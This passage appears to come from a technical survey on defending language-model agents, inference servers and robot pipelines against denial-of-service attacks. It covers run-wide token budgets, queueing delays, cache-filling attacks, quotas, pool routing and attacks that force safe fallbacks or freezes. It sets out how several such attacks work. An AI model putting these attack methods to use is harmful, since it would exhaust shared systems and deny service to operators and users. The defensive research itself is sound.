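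Zhou and colleagues also tried limits on the tokens in a session and on the number of tool calls. These bounded the cost, but the attack still succeeded on most models and used as much of the budget as it could. The researchers therefore describe such limits as throttles that do not stop the abuse. Throttling can still greatly reduce the number of tokens an attack uses. Llama-3.3-70B normally used 260 tokens per task but used 81,830 under attack, a factor of 315. With a run limit of 5,000 tokens, the factor could not exceed about 19. The tests used an emulator and tasks that needed only one tool, so a real agent with longer tasks would need a larger budget, which would also let an attacker use more tokens.

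### One account for the whole run

A run-wide budget covers everything from the first call to the last. Every call carries the same run identifier, including calls by sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of the task. All these calls count against the same budget, which is tracked in one shared ledger.

A call starts only if its prompt plus its output limit fits within the balance, as with a budget divided among several calls for one answer. Because sub-agents can run at the same time, the software also reserves this amount when the call starts. When the call ends, the software records what it used and returns the rest to the balance. The loop that enforces the limit on each answer stays in place, because without it there would be no way to know in advance how much a call might use.

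The software has to check the balance and reserve the tokens in one indivisible step. Suppose 20,000 tokens remain, and three sub-agents each want to make a call that could use 12,000. If all three read the balance before any of them changes it, each call appears to fit, but together they could use 36,000. With a single step, the first call leaves 8,000, and the other two sub-agents have to wait, make a smaller call or stop. If a sub-agent crashes during a call, its tokens should stay reserved until the operator knows how many the call used, since the model may have kept generating after the crash.

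The budget should count prompts as well as output, because an agent usually sends its whole history with every call. Suppose the first prompt has 3,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of output and 1,000 from a tool. Over ten calls, the model generates 10,000 tokens and processes 120,000 prompt tokens, so a budget for output alone would miss more than nine-tenths of the total.

An agent's run needs a limit on elapsed time as well as a token budget, because the agent generates nothing while it waits for a tool that has stopped responding. A limit on the number of steps can end a loop of small calls long before they use up the token budget. This matters most when each step has an effect outside the computer, such as sending an email to a customer.

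The run also needs a closing share, a part of its budget that ordinary work cannot use. An agent that stops halfway may leave a file locked, a hotel room reserved or half of a set of records moved. The closing share is for completing or reversing such steps and reporting what remains to be done. Like the reserve for a fallback, it has to include time as well as tokens. Ordinary code should do as much of the closing as possible, since its running time is easier to bound than a model's.

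### A run with three sub-agents

Suppose an online shop uses an agent with three sub-agents to update its prices. The first reads suppliers' price lists, the second checks the prices against contracts, and the third writes them to the shop's database. The run has a budget of 60,000 tokens, of which 6,000 are reserved for closing, leaving 54,000 for work. Each call can generate up to 4,000 tokens.

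The sub-agents start with prompts of 10,000, 8,000 and 6,000 tokens, so the ledger sets aside 14,000, 12,000 and 10,000. The second and third finish early, after using 9,000 and 6,500 tokens. The first has read a hostile price list and uses its full 14,000, then requests another call. Its prompt is now 15,000 tokens because it includes the earlier output and a 1,000-token tool reply, so the ledger has to set aside 19,000.

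| Moment | Set aside | Used | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 54,000 |
| All three calls running | 36,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Second and third sub-agents finish | 14,000 | 15,500 | 24,500 |
| First sub-agent finishes | 0 | 29,500 | 24,500 |
| First sub-agent starts another call | 19,000 | 29,500 | 5,500 |

If the new call also runs to its limit, 5,500 tokens remain, which is too few for either of the other sub-agents' next prompts. The run has to close with the update unfinished, but the 6,000 tokens reserved for closing are still available, so the agent can restore any prices it has only partly changed.

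A separate cap on each sub-agent would have prevented this. With a cap of 24,000, the ledger would have rejected the first sub-agent's second call, which could have brought its total to 33,000. The other two could then have shared the remaining 24,500. The three caps add up to more than the 54,000 available, which is sensible because the sub-agents will rarely all need their maximum.

Time works the same way. If a ten-minute run reserves its last minute for closing, a call that starts after eight and a half minutes gets a timeout of 30 seconds, even if the usual timeout is two minutes.

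### TokenOps

In August 2026, Microsoft described TokenOps, an open-source system that enforces a budget across a run. A thin layer of code around each model call checks how much of the budget the run has used, then allows, changes or blocks the call.

In an early version, a research agent and a summarizing agent shared a run identifier and a $2 budget but ran in separate processes. Each process kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger.

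TokenOps tries to adjust a run before stopping it. At about 80% of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt or tell the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the call's output or halts the run. Other rules cover repeated actions, oversized tool results and too many calls at once. Ordinary code applies all ten rules, so enforcement does not rely on a model.

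The instruction to answer now is only a soft limit, like the task budgets that Anthropic shows its models, so the ledger must still reject any call that would exceed the remaining budget.

By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared one after each call. This is fast, but several sub-agents can start calls before any of their spending is counted, which can push the system over its limit. A strict check avoids the outdated copy but adds a network round trip to every call. Once TokenOps halts a run, it blocks all further model calls until an operator intervenes, so any closing work that needs a model must happen before the halt.

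In Microsoft's own tests, the mean cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26 out of 27. The sample is small, and finishing within the cap does not mean the answer was right. In its own comparison of five tools, Microsoft presents TokenOps as the only one that enforces a budget for each run, but in its reference list it credits LiteLLM, another of the five, with budgets for agent sessions and with reserving money before a call.

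### How one long request delays everyone else

A run-wide budget protects whoever pays for the run. Gu and colleagues point out that the run can also delay other people using the same server, because all requests share its scheduler and memory.

The simplest case is a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, and each takes a random time *S*. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before the server starts a request:

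*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ)), with ρ = λE[*S*].

E[ ] stands for the average, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. The formula holds only if ρ is below 1. Otherwise, work arrives at least as fast as the server can finish it, and the queue has no stable length.

Suppose one request arrives every five seconds on average, so λ is 0.2. If 99% of requests take 2 seconds and 1% take 100, the average of *S* is 2.98 seconds, ρ is 0.596, and the average of *S*² is 103.96. The mean wait is then 0.2 × 103.96 / (2 × 0.404), or 25.7 seconds. If a limit stops the long requests at 10 seconds, ρ falls to 0.416, the average of *S*² falls to 4.96, and the mean wait falls to 0.85 seconds. If every request took 2 seconds, the mean wait would be 0.67 seconds, so the limit removes nearly all the delay caused by long requests.

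So few requests do so much harm because the formula squares each request's duration. A 100-second request lasts 50 times as long as an ordinary one but adds 2,500 times as much to the average of *S*². More people arrive while it is running, and each waits longer.

The limit also makes the server harder to overload. An attacker would have to send more than 37% of all requests to make the queue grow indefinitely, whereas without the limit it would do so once slightly more than 3% of requests took 100 seconds.

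Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, used this formula to choose an output limit. They measured how response time grew with output length on one graphics processor, assumed a distribution of answer lengths, and gave each limit a score that rose with the quality of the answers and fell with the wait. In their main example, the best limit was 1,600 tokens, which gave a mean wait of 23 seconds, 59% less than with a limit of 3,000 tokens. In a second example, where users gave up after waiting 60 seconds, the best limit was 1,300 tokens, which reduced the share who left from roughly 27% to 12%.

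Yang and colleagues' own examples do not support their conclusion that it is enough to limit a very small fraction of requests. A limit of 1,600 tokens cuts off about 29% of the answers in their distribution, and a limit of 1,300 cuts off 41%. They also score an answer cut to half its length as half as good, but half a database command may be useless or dangerous. An operator can still use the method with recorded answer lengths and a more realistic value for truncated answers.

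A generous budget for hard questions also delays people who ask easy ones. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) applies the same formula to a server that gives each type of question its own reasoning budget. Suppose 80% of questions take 2 seconds and 20% take 6, again with one arriving every five seconds. The mean wait is 2.4 seconds. If the operator doubles the time for hard questions to 12 seconds, the mean wait rises to 16 seconds. The extra reasoning has to improve the hard answers enough to justify the longer wait.

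### Servers that batch requests

Most language-model services process many requests together, so the single queue is only a starting point. In older batching systems, a batch runs until its longest answer is finished. If each request in a batch of eight has a 1% chance of producing a very long answer, about 8% of batches contain at least one, and the other requests in those batches have to wait for it.

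vLLM and similar servers use continuous batching. After any decoding step, finished requests can leave the batch and waiting ones can take their places. A long request occupies one place for a long time, but short requests continue to pass through the others.

The wait then depends mainly on how much work is ahead in the queue. *Queue management for slo-oriented large language model serving* (2024) estimates this wait as *O*/Θ, where *O* is the number of output tokens the requests ahead will need and Θ is the number of tokens the server generates per second across all requests. If 40 requests of 200 tokens each are ahead and the server generates 1,000 tokens a second, the wait is 8 seconds. If one of the 40 needs 4,000 tokens instead, the wait is 11.8 seconds. On a server that handled one request at a time at 50 tokens a second, the same change would add 76 seconds.

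This protection depends on memory, because the server can batch only as many requests as fit in its key-value cache. Each running request takes up space there for its prompt and its output so far. If every prompt and answer doubled in length, the queue would contain twice as many output tokens and the batch would hold half as many requests, so the wait would be about four times as long.

### When memory runs out

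*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well continuous batching protects ordinary users. When between half and three-quarters of the requests to a vLLM server came from LoopLLM, the repetition attack, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer, because every decoding step must read the stored tokens of all running requests.

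The researchers then designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which first fills the cache so that new requests cannot start. By default, vLLM admits requests in order, so a large request that doesn't fit blocks smaller ones behind it that would fit. The attack then keeps the cache almost full, which forces the scheduler to interrupt running requests and later restore or recompute their stored tokens. A simpler version of the attack raised the mean wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B.

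Continuous batching protects other users well only while the server has spare memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on output length alone are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their full comparison supports a weaker claim. LoopLLM raised the mean wait on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds, and the 99th percentile reached 58 seconds. On a DeepSeek model, an older attack called ExtendAttack raised the mean wait to 13.3 seconds, more than the 5.3 seconds of the simpler Fill and Squeeze. In both cases, the scheduler had to interrupt hundreds of requests, which suggests that the long outputs had filled the memory without any special strategy.

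A hard output limit therefore still helps on a batching server, because it caps the memory each request can occupy. The operator can also let small requests overtake a large one that does not fit in memory. This removes most of the blocking, but if small requests keep arriving, a legitimate user with a long document may wait indefinitely. It also doesn't affect requests already running, which continue to slow token generation for everyone. The researchers also found that spreading the model over eight processors instead of two gave the server enough memory to neutralize an attack of the same strength.

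### Quotas for each user

A limit on each request does not stop one user from sending many requests. Wang and colleagues argue that a memory quota for each user would keep any single user from filling the cache.

Suppose a server has room for 200,000 tokens, and ordinary requests occupy 150,000 at the busiest hour. If each user has a quota of 40,000, it takes two users to fill the remaining 50,000. The operator should size the quota for the busiest hour, since the researchers found that heavy ordinary traffic made the attack about 40% cheaper. The quota should also count a request's prompt and full output limit from the start, because the request may need all of that memory later.

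A daily quota does not give the same protection. A user with a million tokens a day could fill this server's cache and have 800,000 left. Many services therefore also limit the rate. In a common design, each user has an allowance that holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a second, so nobody can use more than *b* + *rt* tokens in *t* seconds. With *b* at 20,000 and *r* at 50, a user can use up to 23,000 tokens in a minute and 200,000 in an hour.

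How well a quota works depends on how the service defines a user. If an attacker can open 20 accounts, a limit on each account mostly raises the number of accounts needed. A quota for each paying customer is harder to evade, and a free service could make all its unverified accounts share one quota. All the sub-agents in a run should likewise count as one user. Otherwise, an agent could increase its share of the server by starting more of them.

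### Ranking users by what they have used

A fixed quota applies equally to careful and hostile users. In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduler that adjusts each user's priority score according to past use. When a request finishes, the scheduler compares its running time, processor load, memory use, prompt length and output length with those of ordinary requests. The user's score rises if the request looks normal and falls sharply if it looks abnormal on two combined measures. Users who have not had a turn for a long time gradually recover lost points. Each user has a separate queue, and the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores.

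The score also determines how long a user's answers can be. If *s* is the current score and *s*₀ the starting score, the length limit is

*L*min + (*s*/*s*₀)(*L*max − *L*min),

where *L*max is the system's maximum and *L*min is twice the average output length. If the average is 200 tokens and the maximum is 4,000, a user whose score has fallen to half gets a limit of 2,200. Beyond that point, the software only makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, so the server still has to enforce *L*max as a hard limit.

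The researchers simulated ten users with five requests each and tested three attacks on six models. Under one attack, the scheduler completed nearly 500% more ordinary requests in the same time than a server that handled requests in order of arrival, and about 200% more than one that gave users equal turns. Total processing time fell by about half.

Zhang and colleagues say that, without an attack, the method performs comparably to the simpler schedulers. This is fair for five of the six models, four of which ran faster than when requests were handled in order of arrival. On Llama70B, however, the total time rose 67%, from 4,750 to 7,916 seconds. Since most traffic is not hostile, an operator would need to find out what caused this slowdown before using the method with a large model.

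The method also updates an account's score only after a request has finished, so the first long request from any account runs at full priority. New accounts start with a full score, so an attacker with a supply of them could avoid much of the penalty. The scheduler therefore works best alongside a quota for each customer.

### Separate servers for short and long requests

An operator with many servers can send long and short requests to separate servers. In *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the servers into a short pool and a long pool. A router adds the estimated length of the prompt to the request's output limit and sends the request to the short pool if the total is at most 8,192 tokens. The split also saves memory. In one of their examples, a processor set up for requests of up to 64,000 tokens can run about 16 at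 once. The same processor can run about 128 if no request exceeds 8,000 tokens.

Early versions of the router assigned requests to pools by prompt length alone. Short prompts with long answers therefore went to the short pool, where the answers used up the memory and the server had to keep interrupting requests. Most attacks on output length also pair a short prompt with a long answer. Once the router also takes the output limit into account, and the server enforces that limit, such a request cannot enter the short pool and then outgrow it.

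In simulations based on two records of real traffic, the method needed 17% and 39% fewer processors. Only 8% of requests in the first record went to the long pool, but they needed 229 of the 301 server instances.

The savings made responses slower. In the same simulation, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.91 to 1.60 seconds, and the 99th-percentile time per token rose from 13 to 29 milliseconds. At those per-token times, an operator who allows 5 seconds for decoding could fit 384 tokens before the change but only 172 afterwards. A token budget calculated before such a change would no longer keep responses within the deadline.

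*Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a better result with a very similar method, the same model and the same two sources of traffic. Processor time fell by 31% to 42%, and the 99th percentile wait for the first token fell by 6%. The results may differ because the simulated systems had different amounts of spare capacity. Chen and colleagues attribute their longer delays to running fewer processors closer to their limits. Whichever result is more typical, the operator should measure response times again after dividing the servers.

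Chen and colleagues did not test the method under attack. If an attacker requests long outputs, the damage should mostly stay in the long pool, so users with short requests are fairly safe. Users with long requests are more exposed, because the long pool ran at about 97% of capacity in the simulation. In a single queue at that load, 1/(1 − ρ) is about 33, compared with 2.5 in the earlier example, so even a few extra long requests could cause severe delays. The long pool therefore needs the strictest quotas and more spare capacity than past traffic would require.

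## Testing the defence against an attacker who adapts

Past traffic is a poor guide to whether the limits will hold, because an attacker can choose requests unlike any in the record. The operator therefore has to attack the system before relying on it. Before that test, the operator needs to check how the system behaves on ordinary inputs and whether the limits work at all, because the results of an attack mean little without that knowledge.

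### Ordinary runs and injected faults

The operator first runs ordinary inputs, both on an idle machine and under the heaviest load the system will accept. For each run, the operator should log the prompt length, the output length, the wait for the first token, the total time, and whether the model finished or a limit stopped it. The operator should set the limits using one part of these inputs and test them on another. Testing on the same inputs used to set the limits will make the truncation rate look lower than it will be in use.

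Next, the operator replaces the model with a stand-in program that produces faults on command. The table shows some useful faults for the driving assistant, which has a deadline of 10 seconds, a budget of 111 tokens and a fallback that must start within 8 seconds.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Endless output at normal speed | Generation stops after 111 tokens, at about 7.95 s |
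| Endless output at 0.1 s per token | The time limit stops generation after 73 tokens |
| A pause of 12 s before the first token | The separate timer starts the fallback at 8 s |
| The small fallback model fails to load | The simple controller issues its command before 10 s |
| The client disconnects halfway through an answer | The server stops generating and frees the memory |

Answers that end close to the limit need a test too. In the decoding loop described earlier, the end-of-sequence token takes its own step, so the loop counts an answer of 110 tokens as finished but treats a complete answer of 111 tokens as truncated. This is harmless if the operator knows about it. These tests need no hostile inputs, so they can run automatically after every change to the model, the server or the settings.

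### Replaying known attacks

The obvious attacks to replay against the driving assistant are the readable texts from the robot study by Han and colleagues, who suggest using such texts to verify that a robot still meets its safety requirements. In a system with a budget, the slowdown factor matters less than whether a safe action arrives within 10 seconds and how often that action comes from the fallback. If every text triggers the fallback, the limit works, but an attacker holding up a sign with one of these texts can still decide when the car falls back.

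The operator should first confirm that the attack works on the undefended system. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to count a video as evidence only if the SlowTrack attack raised the average number of stored tracks by at least half with the defence off. They left one of the seven videos out of the averages because its rise was only 20%, and including it would have credited the defence with stopping an attack that barely worked.

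If existing attack inputs fail to slow a system down, that is weak evidence that the system is safe. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a re-evaluation of attacks on object detectors in which attacks built for one configuration did not carry over to other model versions, sizes or datasets. An attacker would search for new inputs that slow down the target system, so the operator should do the same when testing it.

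### An attacker who knows the limits

In the last test, the people playing the attacker know the limits, the monitor's thresholds and the fallback rules. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *GateDrain* how much such knowledge can help an attacker. They studied an image-recognition service in which a small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to the pixels made the small model unsure and raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

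The researchers then tried twelve ways to clean up the image before it reached the small model, such as compression and blurring. Against an attacker who didn't know about the cleaning, the best method reduced the share to 85.6%. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, the share returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve. An operator who had only replayed the original attack would have kept a filter that offers almost no protection.

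Knowing a hard limit does not help an attacker exceed it, so the testers should try other goals, such as producing answers that end just before the limit, triggering the fallback on every request, spreading requests over many accounts, or waiting for a quota to refill and then using it all at once. Each goal needs its own search, because the input that causes the longest delay may not trigger the most fallbacks. The testers should report how many attempts they made, since a search that failed after 100 attempts might have succeeded after 10,000.

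### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | Runs in which neither the model nor the fallback delivered a usable action in time | Timing only the model |
| Fallback rate | Share of ordinary inputs that end in the fallback | Averaging over places or hours where it is much higher |
| Truncation rate | Share of ordinary answers that a limit cut off | Counting empty replies as finished |
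| Quality of fallback decisions | Correct and harmful decisions on inputs that triggered the fallback | Testing the fallback on easier, randomly chosen inputs |
| Tail latency of other users | 99th-percentile time for users who are not attacking | Leaving out rejected requests |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the attack until delays and fallbacks return to normal | Ending the test when the attack ends |

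Latency figures can miss much of an attack's harm when they leave out rejected requests. In GateDrain's simulation of the cloud server, the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users rose to about 1,755 milliseconds when 60% of requests were hostile, and was almost the same at 80%. It levelled off because the queue held at most 64 requests of about 27.4 milliseconds each, or 1.75 seconds of work, and the server rejected everything beyond that. The 99th percentile covered only accepted requests, so it did not show that the damage was still growing.

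The same figures allow a rough estimate of recovery time. If ordinary demand is 23 requests a second and the server can handle 36.5, it has spare capacity of 13.5 requests a second, so a full queue takes about 5 seconds to clear once the attack stops. If ordinary demand is 35 requests a second, clearing the queue would take 43 seconds. A robot may take longer to recover than its server, because it still has to restart the task that the fallback interrupted.

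### What zero misses in 3,000 trials shows

If 3,000 trials produce no missed deadlines, the miss rate for inputs like those tested is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without a miss give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. A single miss in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second could miss once every 100 seconds on average at a miss rate of 0.1%. To show a rate below 0.001%, the operator would need about 300,000 trials without a miss. The trials also have to be independent, and consecutive frames of one video are not. If 3,000 frames come from 100 short clips and the frames in each clip tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 100 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3%.

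The phrase "inputs like those tested" excludes an attacker's inputs, because an attacker looks for ones that make the defence fail. In GateDrain, an attacker sent nearly every image to the cloud with carefully chosen pixel changes of at most half a brightness level out of 255. Random changes of the same size left the share sent to the cloud close to its normal 46%, so thousands of random trials would have suggested that such small changes were harmless.

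A limit that holds for any input is better evidence of protection against an attacker than trials are. In one of TrackShield's configurations, the tracker could compare at most 24 tracks with 20 detections in the first matching step, 4 with 19 in the next, and 2 with 4 in the last. This allows at most 564 pairs per frame, however many false objects an attacker adds. The trials are still necessary to show that the code applies the limit and that the permitted work finishes in time.

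### TrackShield's results

TrackShield has the most thorough evaluation of capped work among the defences described here, although it protects a vision tracker rather than a language model. The tests ran on a small computer of the kind used in robots. TrackShield cut the share of frames that missed the 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. Most of that reduction came from deleting suspicious tracks, since fixed limits on matching alone still left 79.6% of frames late.

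The researchers based the 50-millisecond deadline on what the computer could achieve. They first considered 33 milliseconds, a common reference value, but the pipeline exceeded that even without an attack. Under attack with the full defence, the 99th-percentile time was 48.8 milliseconds, so a slightly stricter deadline would have produced many more misses. They also set the limits using clean frames from the same videos they then attacked, an advantage that a camera on an unfamiliar street would not have.

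To measure what the defence costs on ordinary video, they used a standard accuracy score:

score = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity changes) / true objects.

The test video contained 12,075 objects, counting each object once per frame. The defence deletes a track when its anomaly score stays above a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the defence delete more tracks.

| Threshold on ordinary video | Frames with an alarm | Missed objects | Accuracy score |
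|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 3,860 | 57.57% |
| Cautious | 0.5% | 3,975 | 56.75% |
| Default | 5.2% | 4,007 | 56.51% |
| Aggressive | 99.8% | 9,938 | 17.43% |

Gu and colleagues' survey gives slightly different figures, perhaps from an earlier version of the experiment: a loss of 0.97 points at the cautious threshold, and a fall from 57.19 to 14.70 at the aggressive one. Both versions show a small loss at a sensible threshold and a large one when the threshold is too low. At the aggressive setting, the alarm was active on almost every ordinary frame, and a sustained alarm deletes each new track in its first frame. The tracker could therefore follow almost nothing that entered the scene later.

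Sparing new tracks for one frame and relaxing another deletion rule brought the aggressive setting back to 56.99%. But in a test under attack at the cautious threshold, the same change raised the average number of stored tracks from 2.3 to 50.9. The researchers did not measure how much time this would add.

The accuracy and timing results also come from separate runs with different detector settings. The accuracy runs allowed up to 1,986 pairs per frame, compared with 564 in the timing runs, so the paper doesn't show that one configuration achieves both 0.7% misses and a loss of about one point.

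The defence does not restore accuracy during an attack. At the default threshold, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 objects and scored −0.07%, about the same as a tracker that reports nothing. *TrackShield* argues that timely output, even if degraded, gives the rest of the system a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves it acting on outdated data. This is reasonable, but an empty list of objects that arrives on time can look like an empty road, so the software that receives it needs a signal that the limits are active. In the accuracy runs at the default threshold, at least one limit cut off candidates on 11.2% of ordinary frames and on every attacked frame, so a long unbroken run of such frames would be a natural trigger for the fallback.

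The researchers have not tested an attack that avoids the anomaly alarm or targets the steps that the limits leave uncovered.

### Attacks that force the fallback

Once a system has a fallback, an attacker may try to trigger it instead of trying to delay the system. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes such an attack on robots that listen for spoken warnings. Phrases of one to five tokens that sounded like ordinary safety alerts made the robots halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. The robots did what their developers intended, since a robot arm should stop when someone shouts that a person is in danger. If each halt lasts 30 seconds and the attacker repeats the phrase every minute, the robot loses about half its working time.

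Filtering out safety words would stop the attack, but the robot would also ignore genuine warnings. It could instead pause briefly for any warning and stay stopped longer if the warning comes from an emergency button or a recognised voice. This suggestion is untested, and a person in danger may not be near a button.

Images can have a similar effect. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera images so that models that control robot arms would output "do nothing" whatever the instruction. The attack worked 76.2% of the time on average across three models, ranging from 59.8% to 95.4%. The attacker needed full access to the model, which makes this attack harder to carry out than one that uses a spoken phrase.

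No budget prevents either attack, because neither makes the model do more work. A frozen model may answer long before its deadline, and a monitor that checks only time and tokens will detect no problem. Wang and colleagues point out that people can mistake a frozen robot for one on standby or one that has finished its task. The operator should therefore also measure progress, for example with an alarm that sounds when a robot with an unfinished task has not moved for a minute.

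Removing the fallback would usually be worse than keeping it, even though an attacker may use it to force stops. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that a safe stop can turn a delay that might have caused a collision into a loss of service. That trade is worthwhile for a car on a quiet street, but not where stopping is itself dangerous. Stopping is also less attractive for a robot that can keep working safely with a simpler controller. An attacker gains less from a fallback that continues the task slowly than from one that halts it.

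### Attacks that leave other users with a weaker model

Many systems fall back to a smaller model when a larger one is overloaded. An attacker who fills the larger model's queue can lower the quality of other people's answers. GateDrain's simulation shows this attack and the drawbacks of containing it.

The service received 50 requests a second, half of them hostile. Ordinary users sent 46% of their requests to the cloud, or 11.5 a second, and the attacker sent all 25. The combined 36.5 a second was the cloud server's full capacity. The total number of requests had not changed, so an ordinary rate limit on the service would not have detected the attack. The 99th-percentile time for ordinary users rose about tenfold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. With other arrival patterns, the increase ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 times.

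The countermeasure, Bounded Escalation, limits how many requests each account can send to the cloud, without trying to recognise hostile images. It also reserves half the queue for authenticated users (those whose identity the service has verified) and serves them first. An optional shared cap limits the total number of requests from everyone else. If the cloud rejects a request, the user gets the answer the small model has already produced.

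The researchers tested these measures against an attacker who split the hostile requests among 250 accounts.

| Defence | p99, all ordinary users | p99, authenticated users | Legitimate requests rejected, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority only | 5,262 ms | 77 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the shared cap | 1,600 ms | 77 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the shared cap | 85 ms | 72 ms | 52.1% |

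Limits on each account did little for unauthenticated users because each of the 250 accounts stayed below its limit. The shared cap restored fast responses, but it let through only about 15 requests a second, while legitimate unauthenticated users sent 6 and the attacker sent 25. Because the cap applied to both groups alike, it would reject roughly 52% of each group's requests.

Estimated accuracy across all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss fell on the unauthenticated users, who made up 13 of the 25 ordinary clients, so their accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points. *GateDrain* recommends the shared cap only where the service can accept this loss for unauthenticated users or can authenticate most of its clients. Raising the cap to 32 requests a second reduced rejections to about 3%, but the 99th-percentile time returned to about 1.5 seconds.

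Bounded Escalation held up fairly well against attackers who knew its rules. The simulated attackers used between 1 and 2,500 accounts, sent requests just below or above each account's limit, and switched the attack on and off to exploit refilled quotas. The 99th-percentile time for authenticated users stayed below 90 milliseconds, but the service rejected between 20% and 52% of legitimate unauthenticated requests once the attack reached full volume. The simulations covered one server that handles a single request at a time, with no network delay, so a service with batching or spare servers would need its own test.

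Making the small model harder to confuse would not remove the problem, because an attacker who can choose the images can send unaltered ones that are difficult for the small model. With eight random images to choose from, the attacker had at least one such image 99.2% of the time.

### Staying under every separate limit

An attacker can also stay within each limit and still make the whole system late. Suppose the driving assistant's image processing may take up to 1 second, its queue up to 2 and its model up to 8. An input that pushes each stage to just under its limit takes almost 11 seconds and misses the 10-second deadline. The single clock that starts with the camera image prevents this.

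Limits on individual frames or requests can fail when work accumulates across them. If a tracker accepts 500 detections per frame and keeps lost objects for 30 frames, an attacker can build up about 15,000 false tracks without exceeding the limit. *TrackFlood* (2026) proposes capping the detections passed to the tracker, with an additional cap for each region of the image because an attacker can spread false objects across the scene. The regional cap reduced the tracker's input the most, but it also discarded more real objects.

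Defences that protect separate resources can fail, as the pipeline attack AESOP shows. According to the survey, AESOP's creators tested batching, bounded buffers and confidence thresholds in a realistic pipeline of several models. The attack still made the pipeline either lose most of its throughput or discard 96.7% of its data. An operator who measured only the delay of the remaining 3.3% might have concluded that the defence worked.

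Gu and colleagues conclude from such cases in their survey that limits on separate stages guarantee a limit for the whole system only if something tracks the total, as the shared ledger does for an agent's run. They also conclude that when a limit discards a late result, the test has to count the missing result as a failure. Neither measure recovers the discarded data, so a pipeline that needs most of its data would still have to add capacity or switch to a controller that can work without the missing data.

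### The missing end-to-end test

Gu and colleagues report that none of the defences in their survey had been shown to bound a hostile workload from end to end. Their standard for this is a test that passes the workload through at least two different kinds of processing and measures both the resources it uses and the final result, such as missed deadlines, collisions or completed requests. They consider TrackShield the closest because its test covered the whole camera pipeline, but this is not an independent judgement, since Gu also led the work on TrackShield.

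TrackShield's paper, which appeared after the survey, does not close the gap. Its guarantee still covers only the matching of tracks with detections, and excludes other processing, including the object detector and the comparison of objects' appearance. GateDrain measured real processing times but simulated the queue and estimated the defended service's accuracy.

For the driving assistant, an end-to-end test would put hostile text and false objects into the same simulated journey, with the tracker, the language model and the fallback all running on the vehicle's own computer. The simulated car would act on every output it received, including late answers and empty lists. Researchers could compare collisions, unnecessary stops and completed journeys with the defence on and off. Much of the equipment already exists, because SlowTrack's simulator tests measured crashes without such a defence.
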